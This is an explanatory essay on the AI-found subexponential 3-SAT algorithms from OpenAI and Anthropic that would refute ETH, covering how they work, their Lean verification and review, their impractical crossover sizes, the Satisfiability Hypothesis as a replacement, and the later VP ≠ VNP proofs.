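Yu and colleagues call the 2025 winners "human-designed", but *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) reports that the winning solver, AE-Kissat-MAB, had been improved with language models. If so, language models had contributed to a competition winner before SATLUTION, and the comparison was partly between two ways of using them.

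Other systems adapt a solver to one kind of formula. AutoSAT and AutoModSAT start from a simplified solver and let a language model change at most nine of its rules, such as the rule for choosing which variable to guess next. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes how AutoModSAT compiles each proposed change, runs it on representative formulas and uses the results to guide the next proposal. A factory that solves similar formulas every day could benefit from the adapted solver even if it became worse at all other formulas.

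The same approach has produced smaller gains in planning, where a program looks for a series of actions that reaches a goal. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), the best rule a language model developed solved 368 of 720 tasks, compared with 352 for the strongest of 19 existing rules. All the rules ran inside the same simple search, so the result doesn't show that the new rule would beat a complete modern planner.

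Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which uses a language model to evolve programs, became known partly for its rules for packing items into bins. Da Ros and colleagues report that several simple classical rules did better than FunSearch's in more extensive tests later run by Sim and colleagues.

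## The 3-SAT algorithms that AI models produced in October 2026

One view is that AI may reduce the difficulty of NP-complete problems by finding better algorithms, though debates usually treat that difficulty as fixed and ask whether it matters. If P ≠ NP, 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but there is a wide gap between polynomial time and the 1.307^n steps of PPSZ. NVIDIA's SATLUTION did not narrow this gap. Its solvers are faster on competition formulas, but nobody has proved anything new about their worst case.

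The main evidence for this view came on 26 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. Such an algorithm would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic announced a similar result a few hours later. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI says its model found the proof on 16 October and that the company checked it the next day with the proof checker Lean. OpenAI's paper is dated 17 October and was revised on 25 October. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic's model also found its proof on 16 October, and that Anthropic used Lean too.

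### The running times

Both algorithms count the settings that satisfy a formula. As Chen, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set*, restate OpenAI's theorem, the algorithm makes no random choices, uses a polynomial amount of memory and accepts any number of clauses, as long as the clauses have a fixed maximum length. Apart from a polynomial factor, it takes at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

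steps for n variables, where C is a constant. Anthropic's bound has the same form, according to Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the factor log log n disappears from both bounds.

If ETH is true, any program for 3-SAT takes at least as long, in the worst case, as trying every combination of values for some fixed share δ of the variables. In the new bound, the share is C × log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The table uses natural logarithms, as OpenAI's paper does, and sets C to 1.

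| Variables (n) | log log n / √(log n) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.74 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.71 |
| 10^12 | 0.63 |
| 10^100 | 0.36 |
| 10^1,000 | 0.16 |
| 10^10,000 | 0.07 |

For any C, the share eventually falls below any fixed δ, which is enough to refute ETH. But it falls so slowly that the proven bounds beat older algorithms only on formulas far too large to write down.

Neither algorithm runs in polynomial time. For n = 10^100, n^3 is about 2^997, whereas the new bound with C = 1 is 2 to the power of 0.36 × 10^100. An exponent of n^0.99 would be smaller, at 10^99. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new algorithms are compatible with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a weaker conjecture from 1990, because it rules out only exponents like n^0.99. P versus NP also remains open.

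Counting a formula's solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether it has one, because it has one exactly when the count is above zero. Counting can be much harder. 2-SAT is in P, but nobody knows a fast way to count the solutions of 2-SAT formulas. The two algorithms would therefore also refute the counting version of ETH, which is a weaker conjecture than ETH.

### How OpenAI's method reads a count off a curve

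Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the method in the main part of OpenAI's paper with three on-off switches and two rules:

1. switch 1 or switch 2 is on
2. switch 2 or switch 3 is on

Five of the eight settings obey both rules. They are the four with switch 2 on, and the one with switch 2 off and the other two on.

We can count the settings that obey both rules by giving each rule a score of 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not, then multiplying the two scores and adding up the products over all eight settings. The total is 5. If x1, x2 and x3 equal 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the second rule's score is 1 − (1 − x2)(1 − x3).

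Counting is easier when the rules split into groups that share no switches, because one can count each group separately and multiply the results. The two rules here don't split, because switch 2 appears in both.

OpenAI's method changes the rules gradually until they do. It introduces a number T, which Dias and Lima compare to a dial, and replaces x2 in the second rule with (1 − T) × x2 + T × x3. At T = 0 this expression equals x2, so the total is the count we want. At T = 1 it equals x3, so the second rule becomes "switch 3 or switch 3" and no longer involves switch 2.

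In between, the total changes in a straight line. If switch 3 is on, the second rule scores 1 whatever T is, and three of the four settings of switches 1 and 2 obey the first rule, so these settings contribute 3. If switch 3 is off, the second rule scores 1 − T when switch 2 is on and 0 when it is off. With switch 2 on, switch 1 can be on or off, so these two settings contribute 2(1 − T). The total is 3 + 2(1 − T) = 5 − 2T.

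The algorithm can find this line from T = 1 alone, where the rules split:

- *Height:* Three settings of switches 1 and 2 obey the first rule, and one setting of switch 3 obeys the second. The total at T = 1 is 3 × 1 = 3.
- *Slope:* As T increases, the second rule's score changes at the rate (1 − x3)(x3 − x2). Since x3 is 0 or 1, this equals −(1 − x3) × x2, which is −1 when switch 3 is off and switch 2 is on, and otherwise 0. Two settings of switches 1 and 2 obey the first rule with switch 2 on, and one setting of switch 3 is off, so the slope is −(2 × 1) = −2.

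A line with height 3 at T = 1 and slope −2 has height 5 at T = 0. The algorithm has therefore counted the solutions of the original rules using only a version that splits.

### From three switches to any formula

In a large formula, the total is a polynomial in T of high degree, so its height and slope at a single point don't determine it. Determining a polynomial of degree d takes d + 1 facts. The algorithm gets these by calculating the height, the slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on, at several values of T. This is a standard technique called Hermite interpolation.

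A hard formula also has too many links between its variables to cut them all at any one position. The algorithm therefore uses a few summaries of each group, such as how many of its switches are on. Rules in other groups may depend on these summaries but not on the switches themselves. The algorithm tries every combination of summary values, and for each one it can again treat the groups separately.

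At each position of the dial, the algorithm counts within groups, goes through the summaries and calculates the rates of change. Smaller groups make the counting faster but require more summaries. Using fewer positions means calculating more rates of change at each one. In OpenAI's construction, all three steps take subexponential time. It uses about √(log n)/(log log n)^2 groups, so the share of the variables in any one group shrinks towards zero as n grows. Counting within a group by trying every setting therefore takes subexponential time.

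The degree of the polynomial stays low enough only if no variable appears in more than three clauses. Two steps bring any formula into this form and still let the algorithm count the original formula's solutions. First, sparsification, a technique that Impagliazzo and Paturi developed with Francis Zane, splits the formula into many formulas with few clauses each. No two of these share a solution, so their solution counts add up to the original formula's count.

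The second step replaces a variable that appears in several clauses with copies, one for each clause. For a variable in ten clauses, it also adds ten new clauses, "(not x1) or x2", "(not x2) or x3" and so on up to "(not x10) or x1". These force the copies to be equal, because if one copy is true, the next must be too, and the last new clause links x10 back to x1. Each copy then appears in one original clause and two new ones.

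For formulas with few clauses per variable, this leads to an exponent proportional to n(log log n)^2/√(log n). OpenAI gets the same exponent for all formulas by using a variant that replaces clauses with equations about odd and even numbers. OpenAI states a slightly better bound as its main result. That bound comes from an appendix, where the algorithm combines tables of numbers along a network, as Anthropic's does.

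The basic form of the interpolation method can't become much faster. To cut a link at a position, the weight of a variable in a rule has to fall from 1 at T = 0 to 0 at that position. A low-degree polynomial can be zero at only a few positions, so at least one position still has most of its links. Dias and Lima prove that on typical random formulas with more than three clauses per variable, the basic form takes at least 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c. Their proof doesn't cover the variant with equations or the method in the appendix.

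### How Anthropic's method combines tables

The three switches can also illustrate Anthropic's approach. Make a table for each rule that lists how many settings of its other switch obey it, for each value of switch 2:

| Switch 2 | Rule 1: settings of switch 1 | Rule 2: settings of switch 3 |
|---|---|---|
| on | 2 | 2 |
| off | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the entries in each row and adding the products gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Merging tables by summing over the values they share is called contraction.

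Majdoddin, who wrote his analysis with Anthropic's Claude models, describes how the algorithm turns a formula into a network in which every two tables share a string of bits. The count is a sum over all possible strings. Merging the tables two at a time takes too long, because a merged table needs an entry for every combination of the strings that link it to the rest of the network. With 300 tables, any order of merging eventually produces a table that covers between 100 and 200 of the originals. At least 100 × 200 = 20,000 of the 44,850 shared strings link it to the remaining tables. It therefore needs an entry for every combination of about 45% of all the bits, so the time is still exponential.

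Anthropic's algorithm avoids this by using different orders of merging for different parts of the sum. When two tables share a string, the algorithm gives each table its own copy and includes a test that equals 1 if the copies agree and 0 if they don't. This test can be written as a sum of simpler terms. For a single bit, let s be 1 if the first copy is 0 and −1 if it is 1, and define t in the same way for the second copy. The test is then (1 + s × t)/2. Neither of its two terms, 1/2 and s × t/2, has a factor that depends on both copies, so the tables are no longer linked within each term.

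Splitting every test like this would gain nothing, because the number of terms doubles with each bit. Instead, the algorithm rewrites the tests on a whole set of links at once, as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs. Each term still contains links, but it has an order of merging that requires little computation. The terms add up exactly to the original tests, so the final count is exact.

Within each term, the algorithm merges groups of tables into a smaller network of the same kind, then treats that network in the same way. Each additional level of this recursion squares the number of tables and divides the exponent per bit by a constant, which is √2 in the version that Majdoddin analyses. Two levels therefore halve the exponent per bit but raise the number of tables to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. This multiplies the logarithm of the number of tables by four,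 so the exponent per bit falls in proportion to one over the square root of that logarithm. That square root is the source of the √(log n) in the running time and the reason the gain is so slow.

The method hardly helps on small networks. Majdoddin finds that with three tables it is no better than ordinary matrix multiplication. With four, it takes about N^3.93 steps instead of N^4, where N is the number of possible strings on a link. This small gain depends on two recent preprints about matrix multiplication.

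### What Lean and the experts have confirmed

NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that both companies published a proof in ordinary mathematical language and another in Lean. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms of logic and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to affect the others.

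According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker running time than its paper, but one that still refutes ETH. An error in the rest of the paper could therefore change the exact exponent without saving the hypothesis. Majdoddin's description of Anthropic's Lean proof mentions a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This suggests that the proof covers the algorithm's running time as well as the correctness of its count.

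Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its authors intended. Eurasia Review notes that Anthropic made this point about another of its Lean proofs. A Lean proof refutes ETH only if its formal statement correctly defines 3-SAT, an algorithm and a step of computation. For instance, if the statement counted multiplying two numbers as one step regardless of their length, an algorithm could do an exponential amount of work in that step. A person has to check these definitions, but can do so without following the whole proof.

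Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are organising an independent examination of the claims. They wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification. Enter.co reports that they asked OpenAI for all the raw data, and the company agreed to publish it and to fund a conference. On 19 November the University of California San Diego, where Impagliazzo and Paturi work, said the examination was still in progress. Eurasia Review's early December account mentions no outcome.

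It does mention a 25 November preprint by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that offers another argument against ETH. If that argument is correct and doesn't depend on the companies' proofs, ETH is false even if both companies made a mistake.

Other specialists have mostly treated the result as correct. Brunner and colleagues state that ETH is false, and Chen and colleagues use OpenAI's theorem to count solutions to another NP-complete problem in subexponential time. Dias and Lima accept OpenAI's proofs but say that they didn't assess them. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), a specialist paper from November, still refers to "reported" algorithms.

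Two companies produced separate proofs refuting ETH and checked them in Lean, and it would be surprising if both were wrong. Papers that build on the result are weaker evidence. They don't confirm it, though their authors have some reason to look for mistakes. Until the independent experts report, the refutation remains a machine-checked claim rather than an established theorem.

### How the reviewers reacted

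In AFP's interview with the three organisers, published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams felt vindicated but Impagliazzo was less cheerful. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof and whose hand he could shake. According to Geekweek, he also told reporters he was completely shocked that both companies' models reached the result on the same day.

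The three disagreed about the future of their profession. Paturi believes that people will still be able to shape and advance the frontier of research, and encourages students to join the field and learn to use the new tools. Williams expects a major revolution and thinks the field is well worth entering, but accepts that some people may no longer want to work in it. Impagliazzo pointed out that the same researchers used to solve problems, verify the solutions and explain them. He now expects AI to do most of the solving and people to do the rest, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

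Williams thinks the result could lead to much more efficient computing in many areas, although it is still theoretical, but Impagliazzo expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field. According to NDTV, the theorist Daniel Lokshtanov said that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look. Brunner and colleagues are more optimistic, because many results that relied on ETH survive in a slightly weaker form.

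### Criticism of the release

On 6 October OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, many of them hard to read. For the ETH proof, it gave outside experts early access. Geekweek reports that three scientists spent ten days making the proof more readable before OpenAI released it. Critics objected that a private company had chosen its own reviewers.

AGMAI, a panel that OpenAI set up to advise it on mathematics, was one of the critics. A day before the announcement, the panel recommended that AI companies stop giving selected people early access to results. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists its reasons: access is unequal, the company uses the reputations of the people it picks, and its selection may be biased. The panel wanted companies to publish results in scientific repositories with Lean proofs, explain how they chose the problems, and pay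 experts to analyse the results.

The organisers' refusal to certify the proof partly addresses the objection about borrowed reputation. Early access gave a few people a head start of only ten days and gave the rest of the field a more readable paper. But funding experts after publication, as the panel proposed, could have produced the same improvement without the head start.

There is a larger inequality in access to the models. Paturi said that publishing a proof doesn't give other researchers the tools that produced it, and that "a company's announcement cannot substitute for the community's assessment". Williams also found it worrying that companies control these models, though he thinks the companies are aware of their responsibility. Impagliazzo thinks that the thinking behind a solution is often more valuable than the solution. A human discoverer would share that thinking, and he considers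 access to the model the closest researchers can get to it.

### How much credit belongs to reinforcement learning or scale

The accounts of the October announcements don't give enough information to credit the discovery to reinforcement learning, more computing power or a particular combination of the two. Enter.co describes OpenAI's model only as internal and doesn't report how the company trained it, how much computing power the search for the proof used, or what instructions people gave the model.

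Reinforcement learning probably contributed, since developers commonly use it to train models to reason at length, and Lean can supply a verifiable reward for mathematical proofs. To estimate its contribution, researchers would have to compare similar models with and without such training, as they can with DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They would also have to repeat the search with different amounts of computing power to estimate the contribution of scale. Both experiments require access to the models.

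How often the models failed also matters. Solving one famous problem on the first request would be more impressive than solving one out of a thousand, although the proof would be equally useful. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts suggest that its models worked on many problems, which is a good reason for companies to explain how they select problems, as AGMAI recommends.

Two companies with separately trained models reached the same bound at about the same time, which is some evidence that the discovery didn't depend on one company's secret method. The strongest models may have first become able to find this result that autumn. But the companies may have used similar methods, and nobody outside them knows how long each had been trying.

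Dias and Lima describe OpenAI's method as a combination of Hermite interpolation, sparsification, error-correcting codes and a new way of gradually changing the clauses. People had already developed the first three, and sparsification comes from the inventors of ETH. The models found a combination that works, which researchers had failed to do in the 27 years since Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed ETH.

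Some of the papers that followed are more open about how people and AI models divided the work. Majdoddin names the two Claude models he used and says that they searched the literature, developed the proofs, wrote the programs and drafted the text, while he chose the questions and decided which statements to keep. Brunner and colleagues credit their main ideas to discussions among themselves. They used an OpenAI model to help write the paper, find related work, and develop and check details of proofs.

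### Other discoveries that support the third view

AI has also helped researchers find faster algorithms for other problems. One is to find four points such that all four triples among them appear on a given list of triples. Checking every set of four takes time proportional to n^4 for n points, and theorists had conjectured that no algorithm could reduce the exponent below 4. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) describes an algorithm that takes n^(4−ε) steps for some fixed ε above zero. AI helped find two different proofs.

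The discovery leads to a faster algorithm for Max-3-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. The algorithm divides the n variables into four equal groups and makes one point for every setting of each group, which gives about 2^(n/4) points per group. Choosing one point from each group gives a setting of all the variables. Each clause involves at most three groups, so the number of clauses a setting satisfies can be computed from triples of its points. Trying every choice of four points takes about 2^n steps, and the new algorithm takes about 2^((1−ε/4)n). Earlier algorithms reduced the exponent only by a fraction that shrinks to zero as n grows.

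This is still exponential time, so it is a less fundamental change than refuting ETH. The paper suggests that people may have missed such combinations of techniques because they are hard to find, and that AI makes them easier to find. The same explanation would fit OpenAI's method for 3-SAT.

Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes further results that the companies announced in November. OpenAI claims to have found the best possible exponent for multiplying n by n matrices, 2.25, which means about n^2.25 steps instead of the school method's n^3. It also claims to have reduced the number of steps in the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners use constantly, from about n log n to about n√(log n). The main claims have Lean proofs, but the algorithms' practical value will depend on how well they run on real hardware.

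AI can also produce proofs that fast algorithms don't exist. On 23 November both companies published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Roughly, VP contains formulas that a computer can evaluate with relatively few additions and multiplications, and VNP contains formulas that are easy to define but may need far more. Anthropic's Lean proof has passed three independently written checkers, but Root.cz found no public record of a full review by human experts.

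A proof of VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle P versus NP, because deciding whether a solution exists may be easier than evaluating such a formula. But after these results, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

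## What the new algorithms change and what they leave in place

If the proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic are correct, they matter a great deal to theorists, but they don't yet help anyone who has a formula to solve. Two analyses show how far the algorithms are from practical use.

### How large a formula has to be

For formulas with n variables and at most a fixed number of clauses per variable, the new bounds have the form 2^(C × n/√(log n)). Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, so the new bound is smaller only when log n exceeds C². Doubling C quadruples the number of digits in the smallest n at which the algorithm is a proven improvement.

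OpenAI's paper leaves the value of C unspecified. Dias and Lima first worked out what different values would mean for formulas with any number of clauses, where the exponent has the extra factor log log n. With C = 2, the bound is lower than the time needed to try every setting once a formula has about 10^32 variables. That threshold rises to about 10^126 variables with C = 3 and about 10^3,517 with C = 10.

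They then worked out the constant in OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. The algorithm turns such a formula into a network with at least two links for every occurrence of a variable. Let λ be the binary logarithm of the number of variables plus clauses. Each link adds at least 16,077/√λ to the exponent of the proven running time, so each variable adds at least 32,154/√λ. Brute force, which tries both values of every variable, adds only 1 per variable. The proof therefore guarantees no gain over brute force unless √λ is above 32,154, which requires a formula with more than about 2^(1.03 billion) variables and clauses combined.

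As long as λ is below 131,072, OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting instead of using its new method. To reach that value, a formula would need so many variables and clauses that their number would have more than a billion binary digits. A phone could store that number in about 130 megabytes, but nothing could store the formula, because the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80, has only 266 binary digits. With 4.26 clauses per variable, close to the threshold where random formulas are hardest, the network has about 45 links per variable, and the number of variables would need some 530 billion digits.

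The proven bound is probably not far above the algorithm's real running time. In a few small cases, Dias and Lima counted exactly how many terms the method goes through, and the logarithm of the count was only 10 to 13% below the estimate used to derive the bound.

Majdoddin compared Anthropic's algorithm with the best known algorithms, which are harder to beat than exhaustive search. The first two rows of the table come from Dias and Lima, and the others come from Majdoddin.

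| Algorithm | Formulas | Compared with | Proven bound wins from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | limited number of clauses per variable | trying every setting | 2^(1.03 billion) variables and clauses, at the least |
| OpenAI's | 4.26 clauses per variable | trying every setting | 2^(530 billion) variables, at the least |
| OpenAI's | one clause per variable | best known algorithms | 2^(44 billion) clauses |
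| Anthropic's, as published | one clause per variable | best known algorithms | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Anthropic's, improved | one clause per variable | best known algorithms | 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic's, as published | any 3-SAT formula | best known algorithms | 2^(2.2 trillion) variables |
| Anthropic's, improved | any 3-SAT formula | best known algorithms | 2^(8.6 billion) variables |

Majdoddin produced the improved versions. He used the smallest groups of tables that the method allows, replaced Anthropic's estimate of the number of links with an exact count, and handled the smallest networks with a better method than brute force. Even 2^420 is about 10^126, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

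Most of the spread in the table comes from the constants in the two algorithms and the number of clauses per variable. One clause per variable is a favourable case, and at 4.26 clauses per variable, Majdoddin's improved figure for Anthropic's algorithm rises to about 2^10,766 clauses. For arbitrary formulas, the algorithm first has to apply sparsification, which can leave many clauses per variable and raise the figure further. The choice of baseline seems to matter less. Tulsyan independently compared Anthropic's bound with trying every setting and also got 2^33,858 for one clause per variable.

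Better bookkeeping won't make Anthropic's method practical for general 3-SAT. Majdoddin proves a limit for a class of algorithms that, like Anthropic's, merge tables arranged in a grid. With K tables, every algorithm in the class has an exponent of at least 1/log₂ K for each bit on the links. Beating the best known 3-SAT algorithms requires an exponent on the order of 1/10,000, so log₂ K has to be in the thousands. Majdoddin calculates that no algorithm in the class can beat them on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. If the exponent fell like 1/√K, 100 million tables would be enough, but nobody knows a construction that does this. OpenAI's algorithm is outside the class. Even with improvements that Majdoddin could justify but not prove, the problem size at which it overtakes the best known algorithms stays near 2^370,000.

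Both analyses are preprints written within days of the announcements, and both assume the companies' proofs are correct. Majdoddin uses only the leading term of each bound, so the true crossover sizes are, if anything, higher. His figures for arbitrary formulas are estimates, and some depend on further assumptions. These uncertainties hardly affect the practical conclusion, because most figures in the table would still be far too large to reach in practice if they had a thousand fewer digits.

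### The hypothesis that could replace ETH

Theorists have used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to show that hundreds of other problems have no algorithm much faster than the known ones. If ETH is false, those proofs lose their premise. Brunner and colleagues, who sign their paper as the MIT Hardness Group, propose to rebuild the proofs on the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm solves satisfiability on formulas of length L in 2^(L^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The October algorithms only divide the exponent by something close to √(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, even n^0.01.

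SH is stated in terms of a formula's length, whereas most proofs that use ETH are stated in terms of its number of variables. Brunner and colleagues prove that this difference doesn't matter, even though a 3-SAT formula with n variables can have on the order of n^3 clauses. Suppose an algorithm took 2^(s^0.9) steps, where s is the number of variables plus clauses. Sparsification can split a formula into, say, 2^(n^0.99) formulas with about n^1.1 clauses each. (The exact powers depend on a constant in the sparsification theorem.) The algorithm would need about 2^(n^(1.1 × 0.9)) = 2^(n^0.99) steps for each of them. Solving them all would therefore take about 2^(2n^0.99) steps, which is fewer than 2^(n^0.995) once n is large. So if 3-SAT can be solved in 2^(s^c) steps for some c below 1, it can also be solved in 2^(n^d) steps for some d below 1, though d is closer to 1 than c is.

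With this equivalence, old proofs carry over almost unchanged. For example, translating 3-SAT into independent set on graphs drawn without crossing lines can square the size of the input. If an algorithm solved this problem on N points in 2^(N^0.49) steps, we could translate a formula of size s into a graph with about s^2 points and solve it in 2^(s^0.98) steps, which SH rules out. The known algorithm, which takes 2^(c√N) steps, is therefore close to the best possible if SH is true. More generally, if the translation raises the size to the power b, SH rules out algorithms that take 2^(N^a) steps for any fixed a below 1/b.

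| Problem | Running time that ETH excluded | Running time that SH excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^0.99) |
| Independent set with n points | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^0.99) |
| Round trip through n points on a map without crossings | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^0.49) |
| Shortest tour of n points in three-dimensional space | 2^(o(n^(2/3))) | 2^(n^0.66) |
| k × k clique | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(k^0.99) |

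Some results on approximation also still hold. Under SH, for some fixed fraction of clauses, no algorithm running in 2^(m^0.99) steps on formulas with m clauses can distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment fails at least that fraction. Brunner and colleagues also extend their results to randomised algorithms, so theorists can probably restate Kane and colleagues' exponential bounds on reinforcement learning, which assumed the randomised version of ETH, with slightly smaller exponents.

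### What SH does not recover

SH can't be used to distinguish between exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor, and for some problems that factor is large. The k × k clique problem has k rows of k points, with lines between some of the points. The task is to pick one point from each row so that every two picked points are joined by a line. Trying every choice takes k^k steps, which is 2^(k log k), and ETH implied that no algorithm could do fundamentally better. SH doesn't rule out an algorithm that takes 2^k steps. For k = 1,000, that would be about 10^301 steps instead of 10^3,000.

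The gap arises because translating a 3-SAT formula of size s into a k × k clique problem gives a k of about s/log s. An algorithm taking 2^k steps would therefore solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^(s/log s) steps, which would be faster than the October algorithms but still consistent with SH. Stefan Szeider has proposed assuming that k × k clique has no such algorithm and deriving the other fine-grained bounds from that.

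This assumption has so far survived the new algorithms, as Molter (2026) explains in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*. The algorithms work on formulas, so k × k clique would first have to be written as one. With one variable per point, the formula has k^2 variables, and the new bounds far exceed k^k steps. Numbering the points in each row and writing each choice in binary takes only about k log k variables. But a clause that forbids choosing two particular points together then involves all the bits of both numbers, so clauses get longer as k grows. The new bounds apply only when clauses have a fixed maximum length.

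Satisfiability without a limit on clause length may stay hard for the same reason. Brunner and colleagues note that one older conjecture about it remains open. The conjecture is that no algorithm solves such formulas in 2^(cn) steps for any fixed c below 1, even if one ignores factors polynomial in the number of clauses. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis looks similar but concerns clauses of fixed lengths, so it is false if ETH is false.

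Molter recovers many of the lost bounds from a standard assumption about finding k points in a network of n that are all joined to one another. The assumption is that no algorithm does this in F(k) × n^c steps, where F is any computable function and the power c is the same for every k. Naming k points takes about k log n bits. Suppose the search can be translated into another problem whose parameter p is about k log n, and that an algorithm solves that problem in 2^(o(p)) steps. Once n is large enough for a given k, the exponent would be at most p/k, or about log n, so the algorithm would take at most about n steps, which would contradict the assumption.

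The argument works only if one can compute how large "large enough" is. The recovered bounds exclude only algorithms for which this threshold can be computed, so they are slightly weaker than the originals. One recovered bound, for colouring networks of small treewidth, includes in its exponent the logarithmic factor that SH loses.

### Problems that the new algorithms are not known to speed up

A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT gives subexponential algorithms for many other problems, including independent set. Majdoddin observes that Anthropic's method also works for Max-3-SAT, which asks for a setting that satisfies as many clauses as possible, if the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables. The method does not extend to Max-3-SAT with more clauses, because sparsification preserves only the settings that satisfy every clause.

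In *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*, Gaspers (2026) names a group of problems that don't seem to benefit from the new algorithms. In the vertex cover problem, for example, a city wants a guard at at least one end of every road, with guards at as few junctions as possible. The October algorithms would solve this in subexponential time. But no subexponential algorithm is known if the guarded junctions must also be connected, so that guards can walk to each other without passing an unguarded junction.

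The condition about roads is easy to write as a formula because each road needs only the clause "a guard at this end or a guard at that end", but connection depends on the whole selection. In a row of three guarded junctions, removing the middle guard separates the other two, even though both roads in the row still have a guard at one end. A natural way to write the connection condition is to give each guarded junction a "parent", another guarded junction one step closer to a chosen starting point. Naming one of n junctions takes log n bits, so the formula has about n log n variables. For a million junctions, that is 20 bits each, or 20 million variables. Dividing n log n by √(log n) leaves an exponent of about n√(log n), which is larger than the exponent of n for trying every selection of junctions.

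The same obstacle appears in connected dominating set, where every junction must have a guard or be next to one and the guards must again form a connected network. It also appears when guards have to work in adjacent pairs, since the encoding must record each guard's partner. A direct encoding of the travelling salesman problem has it too, because writing down the order of n cities takes about n log n bits. Gaspers calls his arguments informal, and someone may find a more compact encoding. For now, progress on these problems consists of lowering the base of an exponential. His paper lowers it from 1.7088 to 1.6444 for connected vertex cover.

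### The proofs that VP ≠ VNP

The October results showed that an important problem was easier than most theorists had believed. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that both companies published on 23 November show instead that some polynomials are hard to compute. They concern arithmetic circuits, which start from variables and constants and combine them by addition and multiplication. VP contains the families of polynomials that such circuits can compute with polynomially many operations, as long as the degree also grows no faster than a polynomial. A polynomial in VNP is the sum of a polynomial in VP over all settings of some of its variables to 0 or 1. The total in the example with three switches, a product of scores added up over eight settings, has this form. With a hundred switches, the sum would have 2^100 terms. VP ≠ VNP means that, for some families of such sums, no circuits can compute the total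 with only polynomially many operations.

In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that it doesn't. His main example, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains, compares the determinant and the permanent, which look almost the same. For a 2 by 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, but the permanent has only plus signs. A 13 by 13 table has more than six billion such products.

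The determinant can be computed quickly because subtracting one row from another leaves it unchanged. A program can use such subtractions to create zeros until only one product is left, which takes about m^3 steps for an m by m table. The same subtraction can change the permanent, even in a 2 by 2 table. If all four entries are 1, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 2. Subtracting the first row from the second turns the second row into zeros, which leaves the determinant at 0 but changes the permanent from 2 to 0.

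Anthropic's paper claims that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of m. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, the claim also covers a polynomial that describes round trips through a network, as well as circuits that only approximate these polynomials.

The result suggests that 3-SAT is hard, because if VP equalled VNP, 3-SAT would probably be easy. It would definitely be easy for small circuits if the two were equal for circuits that use only the constants 1 and −1, since all of NP would then be in P/poly, as *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) notes. Proving that small circuits can't solve 3-SAT therefore requires proving this version of VP ≠ VNP, which the November proofs would do.

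One reason they don't settle P versus NP is that counting solutions can be much harder than deciding whether any exist, as with 2-SAT. If a matrix has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 otherwise, its permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job they can do. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is in P, but nobody knows a fast way to count them all. So even if permanents were proved hard to compute, 3-SAT could still be easy to decide.

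The other reason is that arithmetic circuits are a restricted kind of computer, so a limit on them doesn't automatically apply to all programs. A circuit has to compute the exact polynomial, whereas an ordinary program that receives only zeros and ones only has to give the right values for those inputs. For example, x and x^2 are different polynomials, but they are equal when x is 0 or 1. An ordinary program can also inspect individual digits and use them to decide what to do next, which a circuit of additions and multiplications can't do directly.

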